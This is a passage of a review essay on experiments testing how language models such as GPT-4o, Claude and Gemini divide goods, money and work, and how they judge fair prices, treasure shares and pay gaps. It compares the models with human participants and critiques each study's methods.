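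Across all ten problems, the models proposed equitable allocations about a quarter as often as people did. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each standard, and one answer can meet several. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing.

| | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Highest total | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 | 45.8 |
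| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 68.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 39.7 |

Figures can be compared within a column but not between columns. People's answers were envy-free more often than equitable, for example, but in one problem 28 allocations are envy-free and only one is perfectly equal, so even choosing at random would produce an envy-free allocation more often than an equal one.

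People's preference for equality also had limits. In the same six-good problem, half of the respondents chose (52, 48, 51), which is envy-free, maximin and highest in total, and only 9.3 percent chose (45, 45, 45). They may have considered a gap of 4 small enough to ignore. Or few of them may have found the equal allocation among the 4,096 possible ones, in which case the questionnaire also partly measures how willing people are to work through the arithmetic.

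Human participants and models were closer in their willingness to waste goods. In one problem, two recipients each value one good at 5 and the other two goods at between 46 and 49. Seventy percent of human participants threw away the low-value good, which left payoffs of 49 and 48, and the models also tended to discard it. Discarding it deprives one recipient of 5 units and benefits nobody, so concern for the total or for the worst-off can't explain the choice.

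Hosseini and Khanna conclude that maximin is a secondary aim for the models. Where no allocation was both envy-free and maximin, the models favored the envy-free one, and they chose maximin allocations mainly when these were also envy-free. But in these conflicts the worst-off person's payoff differed little between the two allocations. In the problem with the cheap good, it is 48 under the envy-free allocation and 49 under the maximin one. In another problem, it is 43 and 45, respectively. Even a planner who cares a great deal about the worst-off could give up 1 or 2 points, so these problems are weak evidence of what a model would do if the poorest person stood to lose much more.

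### Using money to even things out

In nine of the ten problems, the most equal allocation is wasteful. The exception has three goods and 5 units of money to divide. One way of dividing the goods gives payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45. This allocation is also maximin and Pareto-optimal, so a planner can choose equality here without waste.

It is also where people and models differed most. Fifty-five percent of people chose the equal allocation. GPT-4o chose it in 8 percent of its answers, Gemini in 2 percent, and Claude and Llama in none. Another 13 percent of people gave the money to person 3, who values person 1's good at 50 and would otherwise envy person 1. Gemini did this in 4 percent of its answers and the other models never did. A dislike of waste cannot explain the models' answers here, though it could explain why a model avoids (45,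 45, 45) when (48, 60, 52) is available.

Hosseini and Khanna then wrote four problems with two people, two goods and 50 units of money, each with exactly one allocation that is equal, envy-free and highest in total. GPT-4o often found that allocation, and the other models rarely did. In one problem, both people value one good at 60 and the other at 40. The person who gets the better good should get 15 units of money and the other person 35, so that each ends up with 75. Claude, Llama and Gemini instead split the money equally, much as the models in the dictator game split whatever sum they were given. With 25 units each, one person ends up with 85 and the other with 65.

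### The same models choosing from a menu

GPT-4o and Claude reversed their behavior when Hosseini and Khanna replaced the open question with a menu. Hosseini and Khanna tested five problems, including the two-person example and the four-good problem above, and drew most of the menu options from the most common human answers. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation more than 60 percent of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70 percent of the time in all but the money problem. In the four-good problem, both chose it more than 80 percent of the time, even though (48, 60, 52) was also on the menu. When asked the open question, GPT-4o had proposed equality in that problem once in 100 answers and Claude never had. Llama and Gemini almost never chose the equal option from the menus.

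A second set of menus contained only unequal allocations. In one menu, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 across the options. GPT-4o picked the option with the smallest gap in 89 percent of its answers and Claude in 73 percent, while Gemini picked the one with the largest gap in 93 percent and Llama in 73 percent. The option with the largest gap also had the highest total, 157, compared with 120 for the next highest.

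In the four-good problem, GPT-4o and Claude choose equality more than 80 percent of the time when given a menu. A third of the people in the questionnaire study chose it, but they had to construct their answers without a menu. Hosseini and Khanna describe the menu as making GPT-4o's choices more human, but both models may well put more weight on equality than people do. Only giving people the same menu would settle this.

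### A different preference or a failed search?

The reversal has two possible explanations. The menu may have changed what the models were aiming at, for instance by drawing attention to the one option with three identical payoffs. Or the models may have favored equality all along but failed, without a menu, to find the equal allocation among 256 options. The menu listed who got which goods without stating the payoffs, so the models still had to add up the values, but only for four or five options.

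The models' written explanations support the second account. They show what Hosseini and Khanna call greedy procedures, in which the model hands out the goods one at a time to people who value them highly. In the four-good problem, these procedures produce all the answers the models give most often. Giving each good to whoever values it most leads to (48, 20, 97). Giving each person their favorite good leads to (48, 40, 52) if the planner throws B away, and to (48, 60, 52) if B goes to person 2, who values it most. The equal allocation gives nobody their favorite good, so a planner who starts by giving people their favorites never reaches it.

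The models also made plain mistakes. In one printed answer, GPT-4o said it was making a "max-min" allocation and gave three people goods they valued at 47, 48 and 20 in total. It then gave the last good to the person with 47, describing them as the one with the lower total, even though another person had only 20.

Hosseini and Khanna used a more direct test, telling the models what to aim for. They asked for the allocation in which everyone values their own share equally and, separately, for the one with the highest total value. The table shows how often the answers met each aim.

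| | Equal payoffs: 3 goods, 2 people | Equal payoffs: 4 goods, 3 people | Equal payoffs: 3 goods and money | Highest total: 3 goods, 2 people | Highest total: 4 goods, 3 people | Highest total: 3 goods and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 13% | 37% | 88% | 39% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 6% | 2% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 0% | 7% | 99% | 77% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 1% | 99% | 96% | 34% |

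Even with only 27 allocations to check, no model found the equal one more than 16 percent of the time. All of them could maximise the total in that problem, which only requires giving each good to the higher bidder. The answer to an open-ended question about fairness is therefore very weak evidence of whether these models like equality, because they mostly could not have acted on such a preference.

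Inability doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's unequal allocations, though. In the money problem, it produced the equal allocation in 37 percent of its answers when the prompt asked for equality, but in only 8 percent when the prompt asked for fairness. So it could often equalise the payoffs but usually did something else when asked for fairness, presumably because it did not treat "fairest" as meaning "equal" in that setting. Claude produced the equal allocation in 2 percent of its answers when asked for equality and in none when asked for fairness, so its proposals in this problem don't show whether it treats the two as the same.

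Llama's and Gemini's choices from the menus seem to show a preference for high totals, but the models' menu choices were easy to shift. In another version, each option came with its payoffs and a sentence naming the standards it met. Llama's most common choice then switched to the perfectly equal allocation in four of the five problems. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that it was reacting to words such as "equitable". But the prompt also included the addition, and Llama may have been unable to do this itself. A menu with payoffs and no labels would separate these two explanations. The same labels moved GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini towards maximin allocations, and telling GPT-4o how many people had chosen each option made it pick equality less often in the six-good problem.

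Showing the models a solved example gave mixed results. The example explained which allocation met which standard in the two-person problem. Afterwards, GPT-4o proposed the equal allocation in 28 percent of its answers to another four-good problem and Claude in 44 percent, both significant increases. In the four-good problem above, GPT-4o proposed it in 3 percent of its answers and Claude never did. The equal allocation is also maximin in the other four-good problem but not in the one above, so perhaps the example mostly taught the models to look after the worst-off.

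Nobody appears to have rerun the ten problems with reasoning models. Using a model that can check all 256 allocations would rule out inability as an explanation. If GPT-4o's menu choices showed what such models consider fair, a reasoning model should propose (45, 45, 45) most of the time. If it checks every allocation and still proposes (48, 60, 52), it prefers an allocation that is better for everyone, and the menu created the preference for equality. The result is hard to predict, since *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger reasoning did not reliably bring models closer to people even when the models only had to judge a share already given.

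### Changing the request, the persona or the stake

When Hosseini and Khanna asked for an allocation "acceptable by all", the "most desirable" one or just "an allocation", instead of the "fairest" one, every model shifted towards the highest total. Telling a model that it cares about a particular standard worked about as badly as setting that standard as the goal. With an equality persona, GPT-4o produced equal payoffs in about 17 percent of its answers and the other models hardly ever did, but all four produced the highest total most of the time when given a persona that cared about it.

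In two of the ten problems, the planner is also a recipient. Having a stake significantly changed the models' answers, though in no consistent direction, but not people's. As person 2 in the four-good problem, GPT-4o most often kept goods worth 20, although as an outsider it had most often given that person 60. Claude kept 40 instead of 60. As person 3, Gemini most often took 97, up from the 52 it gave that person as an outsider.

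GPT-4o's apparent self-sacrifice may result from the prompt rather than from generosity. The prompt for these problems also called for an allocation that the other participants would accept, which would take effect only if everyone agreed. Asking for acceptability had already pushed the models towards the highest total, and the allocation that leaves person 2 with 20 has the highest total.

Changes that should make no difference also altered the answers. Shuffling the goods or the people changed the most common allocation for every model except GPT-4o. Asking for the fixed answer format without first asking for a free answer changed the most common allocation in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With that format, Gemini gave the same envy-free, maximin allocation 99 times out of 100 in the six-good problem, but only 7 times after the researchers reordered the goods.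 The order would not matter to a planner with a settled view of fairness, but it can easily affect the result of a procedure that hands out goods one by one.

### Larger and more realistic problems

In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with standard algorithms on problems with up to eight people and 40 goods, and on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly. An envy-free allocation often does not exist when every good has to go to someone, so they used a weaker standard, under which any envy must disappear once one good is removed from the envied person's share.

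The best algorithm maximises the product of the payoffs, known as Nash welfare, and always meets this weaker standard. In the two-person example it picks (80, 40), whose product is 3,200, over (45, 65), whose product is 2,925. Person 2 envies person 1 because they value person 1's two goods at 60 and their own share at 40. Without A, person 1's share would be worth only 25 to person 2, who would no longer envy it.

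No model matched this algorithm. Claude came closest, with about 99 percent of the highest possible total on the artificial problems and 95 percent on the real ones, and it was fairer than giving each good to the highest bidder. GPT-4o and Gemini did worse overall than letting people take turns picking their favorite remaining good. Calling the goods heirlooms or machines made almost no difference. Listing the values good by good instead of person by person raised the total for all three models. This makes sense if they look for the highest bidder, because that layout puts the competing bids side by side.

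The prompt forbade any text besides the allocation, and the researchers left out OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 because of its cost. The results therefore show what the models could do without writing out any reasoning, and are weak evidence about what the models were aiming at.

Naming a specific standard barely helped in this version of the study. The published version, *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026), reports that stating the standard as a mathematical objective without mentioning fairness works best, because otherwise models mix it with their own ideas of what is fair, which lean towards collective welfare over equal benefits. The earlier prompts told the models to "make the allocation fair" by meeting the standard, which may be why they worked so poorly.

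This also slightly weakens Hosseini and Khanna's evidence that models are unable to find equal allocations. When they asked for equal payoffs, they changed only the last line of the prompt, so it still opened by asking for a fair allocation. Some of the failures may come from combining the two requests, but it seems unlikely that most do, because the models made arithmetic errors and rarely found the equal allocation even in the smallest problem.

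### Handing out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2025, several of which reason before answering. The model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks one at a time to twelve workers, which are smaller language models of varying ability. A worker earns a commission for every task, successful or not, so the number of tasks it receives represents its income. The study used 63 sequences of 50 mathematics and research questions. The same workers tend to do well throughout a sequence, so more tasks succeed when the mayor favours those workers than when it spreads the work around.

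The benchmark measures the return (correct answers divided by computing cost) and the Gini coefficient of the task counts. Its score is the return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

| Who assigns the tasks | One minus Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
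| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: workers with the best return so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

GPT-5's figure is about what would result from sharing all the work equally among five of the twelve workers. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they put the group's output ahead of equality. All the models did divide the work less equally than random choice. But a planner who cared mainly about output should have come much closer to the return of 122 that a simple rule achieved, and no model reached 70. GPT-5's assignments were far more unequal than those made by the rule favoring whoever had the fewest tasks, yet their return was only 14 percent higher. No preference between output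 and equality can explain assignments that were both unequal and inefficient.

Part of the reason may be that models relied on the workers' test scores, which the prompt listed at the start. The list left out running costs, which can be high for strong workers. The number of tasks GPT-5 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.80 with these scores, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. But the two models' allocations followed actual returns about equally closely, so this cannot be the whole reason.

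The setting also gives a model good reasons, unrelated to distributional preferences, to favor able workers. A mayor in charge of a project is supposed to get it done, and the prompt included an instruction to assign work "fairly and efficiently" without specifying how to weigh the two. Many people would call it fair to give more work to those who do it well. A version in which the mayor hands out money unconnected to any task would come closer to measuring the model's preferences for dividing income.

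The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more even-handed. The six lowest-scoring models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all reason before they answer, though o4-mini, which also reasons, came eighth. But when the researchers limited nine models to a single sentence of explanation, inequality rose in eight of them, as more of the work went to fewer workers. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that models become more utilitarian when they think less, but the group's return rose in only five of the nine and fell in the other four.

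## Which prices, shares and pay gaps do models call fair?

When a model divides goods, the result depends on its ability to find a good division as well as on its preferences, and many of the models that Hosseini and Khanna tested lacked that ability. Asking a model whether a given price, share or pay gap is fair removes most of that difficulty. But a judgement is weaker evidence of preferences than a choice is, because someone can call a price unfair and still pay it.

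### Prices and wages

In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a hardware store that sold snow shovels for 15 dollars and raised the price to 20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Respondents could call this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, and 82 percent chose one of the last two. The higher price moves 5 dollars from each buyer to the store, but respondents were not told which of them was richer, so formulas for distributional preferences do little to explain their answers. People seem to object to how the store gained the money.

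Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave the story to GPT-4, a model from 2023. They set the new price at 16, 20, 40 or 100 dollars and assigned the model one of six political identities, from socialist to libertarian. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. The model generally judged larger increases more harshly, and it was more lenient with right-wing identities than with left-wing ones. At 20 dollars, it always answered "unfair" or "very unfair" when assigned a left-wing identity.

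The political label affected the score far more than the price did. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), the socialist label lowered the score by 1.4 points compared with the moderate label, and the libertarian label raised it by 0.9. Each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.006 points, so raising the price from 16 dollars to 100 lowered it by only half a point. The labels alone explain 80 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with 4 percent for the price alone.

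Every prompt included a political label, so the experiment does not show what GPT-4 calls fair without one. The comparison with people is also a weak test, because if left-wing personas always object and libertarian ones rarely do, some mixture of personas will match almost any human percentage. Horton and colleagues suggest that the original respondents leaned left because they lived in Toronto and Vancouver. Horton's first draft, from 2023, used a GPT-3 model and compared its answers with the American population instead. That model objected less often than people had, and Horton suggested that inflation had made a 20-dollar shovel seem cheap. Either explanation could be right, but neither version of the paper tests them. Results for conservatives also differed between the two models. The GPT-3 conservative called every increase unfair, even the one to 16 dollars, while GPT-4's conservatives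 were more lenient than its moderates.

GPT-4 might have memorised a famous example, so the researchers translated the story into ten languages and had GPT-4 write twenty new versions, ten of them meant to provoke different answers. In one new version, a bakery raises the price of bread before a holiday. The gap between socialists and libertarians stayed at 2.2 to 2.4 points in the rewritten stories but fell from 2.3 to 1.4 in translation, where liberals also became slightly more lenient than moderates. Memory of the exact wording therefore cannot explain the English results. But GPT-4 could still have produced them just by learning from its training text what socialists and libertarians usually think of price gouging.

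Judgments about wages also depend on the numbers in the prompt. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (Soatto, 2022) asked people and GPT-3 what hourly wage would be fair for a job moving materials. Mentioning a minimum wage of between 5 and 15 dollars pulled both sets of answers towards that figure. GPT-3's answers were about 5 dollars lower than people's on average, perhaps because its training text was out of date. When the question mentioned an absurd minimum wage of 50 or 100 dollars, most people's answers still followed the number, while most of GPT-3's stayed near their usual level. GPT-3 is obsolete, but anyone asking a newer model for a fair amount should still vary the numbers in the prompt.

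### Shares of a treasure

Han and colleagues compared models and people on identical questions. The human answers came from an experiment that an overlapping team ran in spring 2024 with 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada. Each participant played one of four pirates who had found ten items, and valued each item at 1 to 50 dollars. After learning which items they would get, participants judged their share. For each participant, every model answered the same ten questions in the same order, with its earlier answers still visible, which gave 1,500 answers per model.

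The divisions in the questions met different standards of fairness. To see how these standards differ, suppose three people share five goods, and one of them, Ana, values the goods at 40, 20, 15, 10 and 5.

- Her **proportional share** is a third of the total of 90, or 30.
- Her **maximin share** is the most she could guarantee herself by sorting the goods into three piles and taking the worst one. Her best piles are 40, 20 + 5 and 15 + 10, so her maximin share is 25.
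- A division is **envy-free up to one good** if it meets Cookson and colleagues' weaker standard: removing one good from the envied share ends any envy.
- It is **proportional up to one good** if adding one more good would lift her to her proportional share.

| Ana gets | The others get, at Ana's values | Strictest standard met for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 and 20 | envy-free |
| 20 + 10 = 30 | 40 and 20 | proportional |
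| 15 + 10 = 25 | 40 and 25 | maximin share, and envy-free up to one good |
| 20 | 40 and 30 | envy-free up to one good |
| 5 | 40 and 45 | proportional up to one good |

Proportionality up to one good is a very weak guarantee. Ana's allocation satisfies it even if she gets only a single good worth 5, because adding the good worth 40 would bring her total above her proportional share of 30.

The study used these five standards and two extremes: a share just below the maximin share, and a share worth at least half of everything. When a division met only one of the weaker standards, the participant either got less than a proportional share or envied someone.

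The task had five versions, with 30 people in each. In one, participants saw only their own share and said whether it was acceptable. In the other four, they saw everyone's shares. In two of these, participants said whether their own share was acceptable, and in the other two they said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. One version in each pair also showed how the other pirates valued the shares. The researchers counted declining to swap as judging the share fair.

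The table shows how often each model's answer matched that of its human counterpart, followed by the percentage of shares judged fair under each standard. GPT-5.6 Terra is from 2026, and the other models are from 2024 and 2025.

| | Agreement with people | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 81 | 66 | 46 | 48 | 39 |
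| Phi-4 14B | 67 | 97 | 64 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63 | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 94 | 55 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61 | 100 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 96 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 74 | 41 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 94 | 53 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Agreement of 55 to 67 percent is low. People judged about 55 percent of all the shares fair, so a program that always answered "fair" would have matched them about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did. Larger reasoning models did not agree with people more. Phi-4, with only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), agreed with people most often, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Models and people agreed most on the very small and very large shares, on which people also agreed with one another.

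Agreement is a poor measure of how closely a model resembles people, though. DeepSeek-70B accepted maximin shares 42 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for people. But if its answers are unrelated to those of the people it is paired with, it will match them only about half the time. A model that refused every maximin share would match them 54 percent of the time, so the measure slightly favors a rigid model over one with a human-like mixture of answers.

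### Are models really stricter?

People and models both accepted envy-free shares most often, then proportional ones, and treated the three weaker standards about the same. The main difference is that people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard nearly half the time, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Han and colleagues conclude that models have a higher threshold for fairness than people do.

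Most of this difference comes from one of the two questions. When participants could see everyone's shares, the percentages judged fair were as follows.

| | "Is your share acceptable?" | "Keep it or swap?" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 63 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 46 |

GPT-5.6 Terra is far stricter than people about which shares it calls acceptable, but people are almost as demanding when they can trade. Many people apparently call a share acceptable if it is good enough, even when they would prefer someone else's. The large reasoning models mostly seem to call a share acceptable only if no other share is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional share when it couldn't see the others' shares, but only about a third when it could.

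Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, which supports the same conclusion. A separate language model labelled the main criterion in each answer, and a second one largely agreed with its labels. When the models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could swap shares and the division was not envy-free, 65 to 97 percent of their answers relied only on the model's own payoff. A model that declines a swap may therefore be keeping the most valuable share, so the swap question is a doubtful test of what it considers fair.

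### Swaps that help or hurt someone else

In one version of the swap question, participants also learned how much the other pirates valued each share, so they knew whom a trade would help. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they made each kind of swap when it was available.

| | Only the participant gains | Neither side loses | Only the other gains, at the participant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
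| People | 72 | 48 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 79 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 80 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 85 | 0 |

Models took mutually beneficial trades much more often than people did, and almost never helped another pirate at their own expense. People did so 17 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they are more generous. It comes from only 7 swaps in 41 opportunities, and some of those 7 people may have misread a screen full of numbers.

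The paper's description of the models as "more self-interested" also doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1. It made swaps that benefited only itself about half as often as people did, which explains why it kept its share so often. Phi-4 took almost every trade that benefited only itself in the pirate task. This is harder to reconcile with the dictator game, where Cook and colleagues found that it gave away about half of the pot. The prompts may account for the difference, since asking which share a pirate would like to have suggests picking the most valuable one, while asking how to divide a pot suggests an even split.

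Han and colleagues also replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with prizes or disaster relief. The order of the standards mostly stayed the same, but some individual results changed a lot. When models saw only their own share, Phi-4 accepted every proportional share as a pirate but only 27 percent as a refugee receiving relief supplies. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead accepted more maximin shares as a refugee (43 percent) than as a pirate (7 percent).

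Telling a model that it was generous or selfish had no uniform effect either. When told it was generous, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about a third of the maximin shares, which it otherwise always refused. But its acceptance of shares worth at least half of everything fell from 100 to 37 percent. A generous person might consider such a share too large, so a refusal does not necessarily mean that the share was too small.

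### Training models on human verdicts

To bring models' answers closer to people's, the researchers further trained (fine-tuned) Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B on 1,190 of the human answers. They then tested the models on 310 answers about scenarios that were not in the training set. Phi-4's accuracy rose on the questions about whether a share was acceptable when participants could see all the shares, but only because it now answered "yes" every time. People accepted 73 percent of those shares, so always answering "yes" scores well without distinguishing acceptable shares from unacceptable ones. Phi-4 did not improve on the swap questions, and Gemma's accuracy on them fell by more than 40 percent.

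Han and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, but the temperature setting may also have contributed. They ran Phi-4 at a temperature of zero in the main experiment, which makes a model always give its most likely answer. If they did the same after fine-tuning, a model that had correctly learned that 60 percent of people accept a certain share would still answer "yes" every time. Comparing the model's probability of answering "yes" with the percentage of people who accept each share would show whether it had learned more than the most common answer.

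### Pay gaps from luck and from performance

None of the pirates did anything to earn their share. Many people think a pay gap is fairer if the better-paid person worked harder or performed better. To test this, economists pair up workers who have completed a task and give a prize to one worker in each pair, chosen either by performance or by a coin flip. A spectator who knows which method was used can then move money from the winner to the loser. The starting amounts are the same under both methods, so any difference in how much money spectators move must come from how the winner was chosen.

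Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran this experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University. Workers spent five minutes encoding text, and the winner of each pair started with 6 dollars and the loser with nothing. The researchers compared the students' decisions with pooled results from four representative American samples. They measured inequality with a Gini coefficient, scaled so that it equals 1 if the winner keeps everything. The table also converts each average into the gap it implies for a 6-dollar prize.

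| Spectators | Coin flip decided | Performance decided |
|---|---|---|
| Representative US samples | 0.29 (a gap of $1.74) | 0.57 (a gap of $3.42) |
| MBA students | 0.43 (a gap of $2.58) | 0.61 (a gap of $3.66) |

Both groups left larger gaps when performance rather than luck had decided the winner, but this effect was much greater in the general population. The students also redistributed less when the loser gained only 50 cents for each dollar taken from a lucky winner, leaving the Gini coefficient 0.21 higher. Representative samples hardly react to such costs.

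These averages combine several views of fairness. Egalitarians split the money evenly whatever caused the gap, libertarians leave the gap as it is, and meritocrats equalise gaps that come from luck but let better performers keep more. Preuss and colleagues estimated that 10 percent of the students were egalitarians, 23 percent libertarians and 23 percent meritocrats. The other 44 percent fitted none of these types. Many took more from lucky winners than from better performers, but still left the lucky winners ahead.

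Outside the laboratory, luck and performance are usually mixed. The same team's earlier paper, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, models a spectator who does not know whether the winner performed better. Let f be the fraction of the money that the spectator thinks the worse performer deserves, and π the probability that the winner was the better performer. The spectator's best choice is to move the fraction

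r = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

to the loser. Suppose f is 0.2. If performance certainly decided the winner, π is 1 and the spectator moves 20 percent. If a coin flip decided, π is 0.5 and the spectator moves half. If there was a 50 percent chance that a coin flip decided, π is 0.75 and the spectator moves 35 percent.

In an experiment with 1,170 Americans, spectators moved 27.6 percent of the money on average when luck could decide the winner directly, and 23.3 percent when luck gave one worker an advantage by multiplying their output. Spectators underestimated how often a small advantage decides a contest between evenly matched workers. The difference shrank when the researchers told them how likely it was that the better performer had won. Tests of language models should also compare answers with and without this information, because otherwise a mistake about probabilities could look like tolerance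 of unequal opportunities.

### Models as spectators of earned and lucky gaps

Damiano Paoli at the University of Bologna has put AI systems in the spectator's role in a trial about human oversight. The entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register experiments in advance, describes pairs of workers whose earnings differ because of performance or luck. A human and an AI each decide how to redistribute the money. Human reviewers then see the resulting division, but not the cause of the earnings gap, and can pay a small fee to learn the cause and change the division. Paoli first planned to use ChatGPT-5 but switched to ChatGPT-4.1 in October 2025.

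That trial is complete, but the published summaries report only what the reviewers did and give no figures on whether the AI treated earned gaps differently from gaps due to luck. The reviewers were no more likely to overrule an AI than a human. Paoli, in *Working Papers*, explains their decisions by how unfair they expected the result to be if they did nothing.

The follow-up trial should provide such figures. In *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), 300 people and 300 AI agents each judge one pair of workers whose gap comes from performance and one whose gap comes from luck. These spectators can leave the winner with 4 dollars and the loser with nothing, or give each worker 2 dollars. The reviewers now know the cause of the gap and can pay 30 cents to reverse the decision. The spectators' own choices are a secondary outcome. Paoli registered the trial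 in August 2026 with an end date of March 2027, and no results are out.

This design improves on most tests of language models because the AI's decisions can determine what real workers are paid. It could also help explain why models gave more work to able workers in the town-mayor benchmark. If a model equalises pay gaps caused by luck but not earned ones, rewarding performance is a plausible reason for favouring able workers.

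However, allowing only two divisions will hide moderate views. A spectator who thinks the winner should get 3 dollars and the loser 1 has to choose between two options equally far from that ideal. Nearly half of the MBA students fell outside the three standard types, many because they preferred something in between. A model with similar views would look more extreme than it is. If all 300 AI agents run on the same model, their answers will also not show how AI systems in general judge luck and merit.

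## How does the description of the situation change a model's choice?

A spectator who takes more money from a lucky winner than from a skilled one is responding to a real difference between the cases, but researchers can also change only the description. They can present a split as a currency trade, make the model an adviser instead of a player, name the recipient's political party, or write "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", without changing anyone's payoff. A model whose choices depended only on payoffs would give the same answer each time. Many models change their answers a great deal, while others barely change theirs.

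Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

### Player or adviser

In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Llama 4 Scout gave away 45 percent of the pot as Player A but recommended giving 1 percent when advising Player A. Two Mistral Small models behaved similarly, giving 44 and 51 percent as players and recommending 1 and 6 percent as advisers. The table shows the average shares for Scout and six other models. It also covers a version of the game in which the model advises a user who is selling Japanese yen.

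| Model | Is Player A | Advises Player A | Advises a user selling yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 35% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 53% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A difference in the prompts could explain the drop from player to adviser, since only the adviser prompt stated a goal, which was to get as many points as possible. Recommending 1 percent is good advice for someone with that goal, so it doesn't show that Scout cares less about the recipient when it advises. More surprisingly, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 told a client with the same goal to give half the points to someone who could not retaliate. Either they put fairness above the client's goal or they wrongly expected a low offer to fail. To separate the effect of the role from that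 of the goal, researchers would also need to test an adviser without a stated goal and a player with one.

### The same split disguised as a sale

Cook and colleagues also hid the dictator game inside other situations, a technique they call prompt masking. In one prompt, a user has returned from Japan with yen that a currency service would exchange for, say, 100 dollars. An acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the user can offer a discount. With a 30 percent discount, the user gets 70 dollars and the acquaintance gains 30. If the acquaintance refuses, the user exchanges the yen for 100 dollars. The payoffs are the same as in a dictator game where the dictator offers 30 of 100 dollars and keeps everything if the recipient refuses.

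Scout is advising someone here too, and it had already recommended only 1 percent as an adviser without the disguise, so the disguise may explain little of its fall from 45 percent to zero. Compared with the adviser version, the disguise lowered the recommendation by 14 points for OLMo 2 and Phi 4 Reasoning and by 22 for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. These drops are striking because the yen prompt does not mention that the seller wants as much money as possible. Phi 4's recommendation did not change. In a first-person variant, OLMo 2 offered 15 percent, compared with 51 percent when it split an ordinary pot with the user, and Phi 4 offered 37 percent instead of 54.

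Disguising the game can make a model more or less selfish. In two prompts about a landlord who can lower a tenant's rent, the models suggested or predicted reductions of roughly 6 to 28 percent. Phi 4's reductions were far below the half it usually offered, but Gemma 3, which offered nothing in the ordinary game, suggested or predicted 12 or 13 percent.

Cook and colleagues think that masking works partly by steering models away from what they have learned about dictator and ultimatum games. The models' written reasons support this, but the prompts also differ in who owns the money. In the ordinary game, a pot "must be divided between us", and neither player has a special claim to it. In the masked version, the yen belong to the traveller, who can sell them to an acquaintance at the market rate without being unfair. A model could therefore recommend no discount simply because that is normal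 in a sale.

### A person or an AI on the other side

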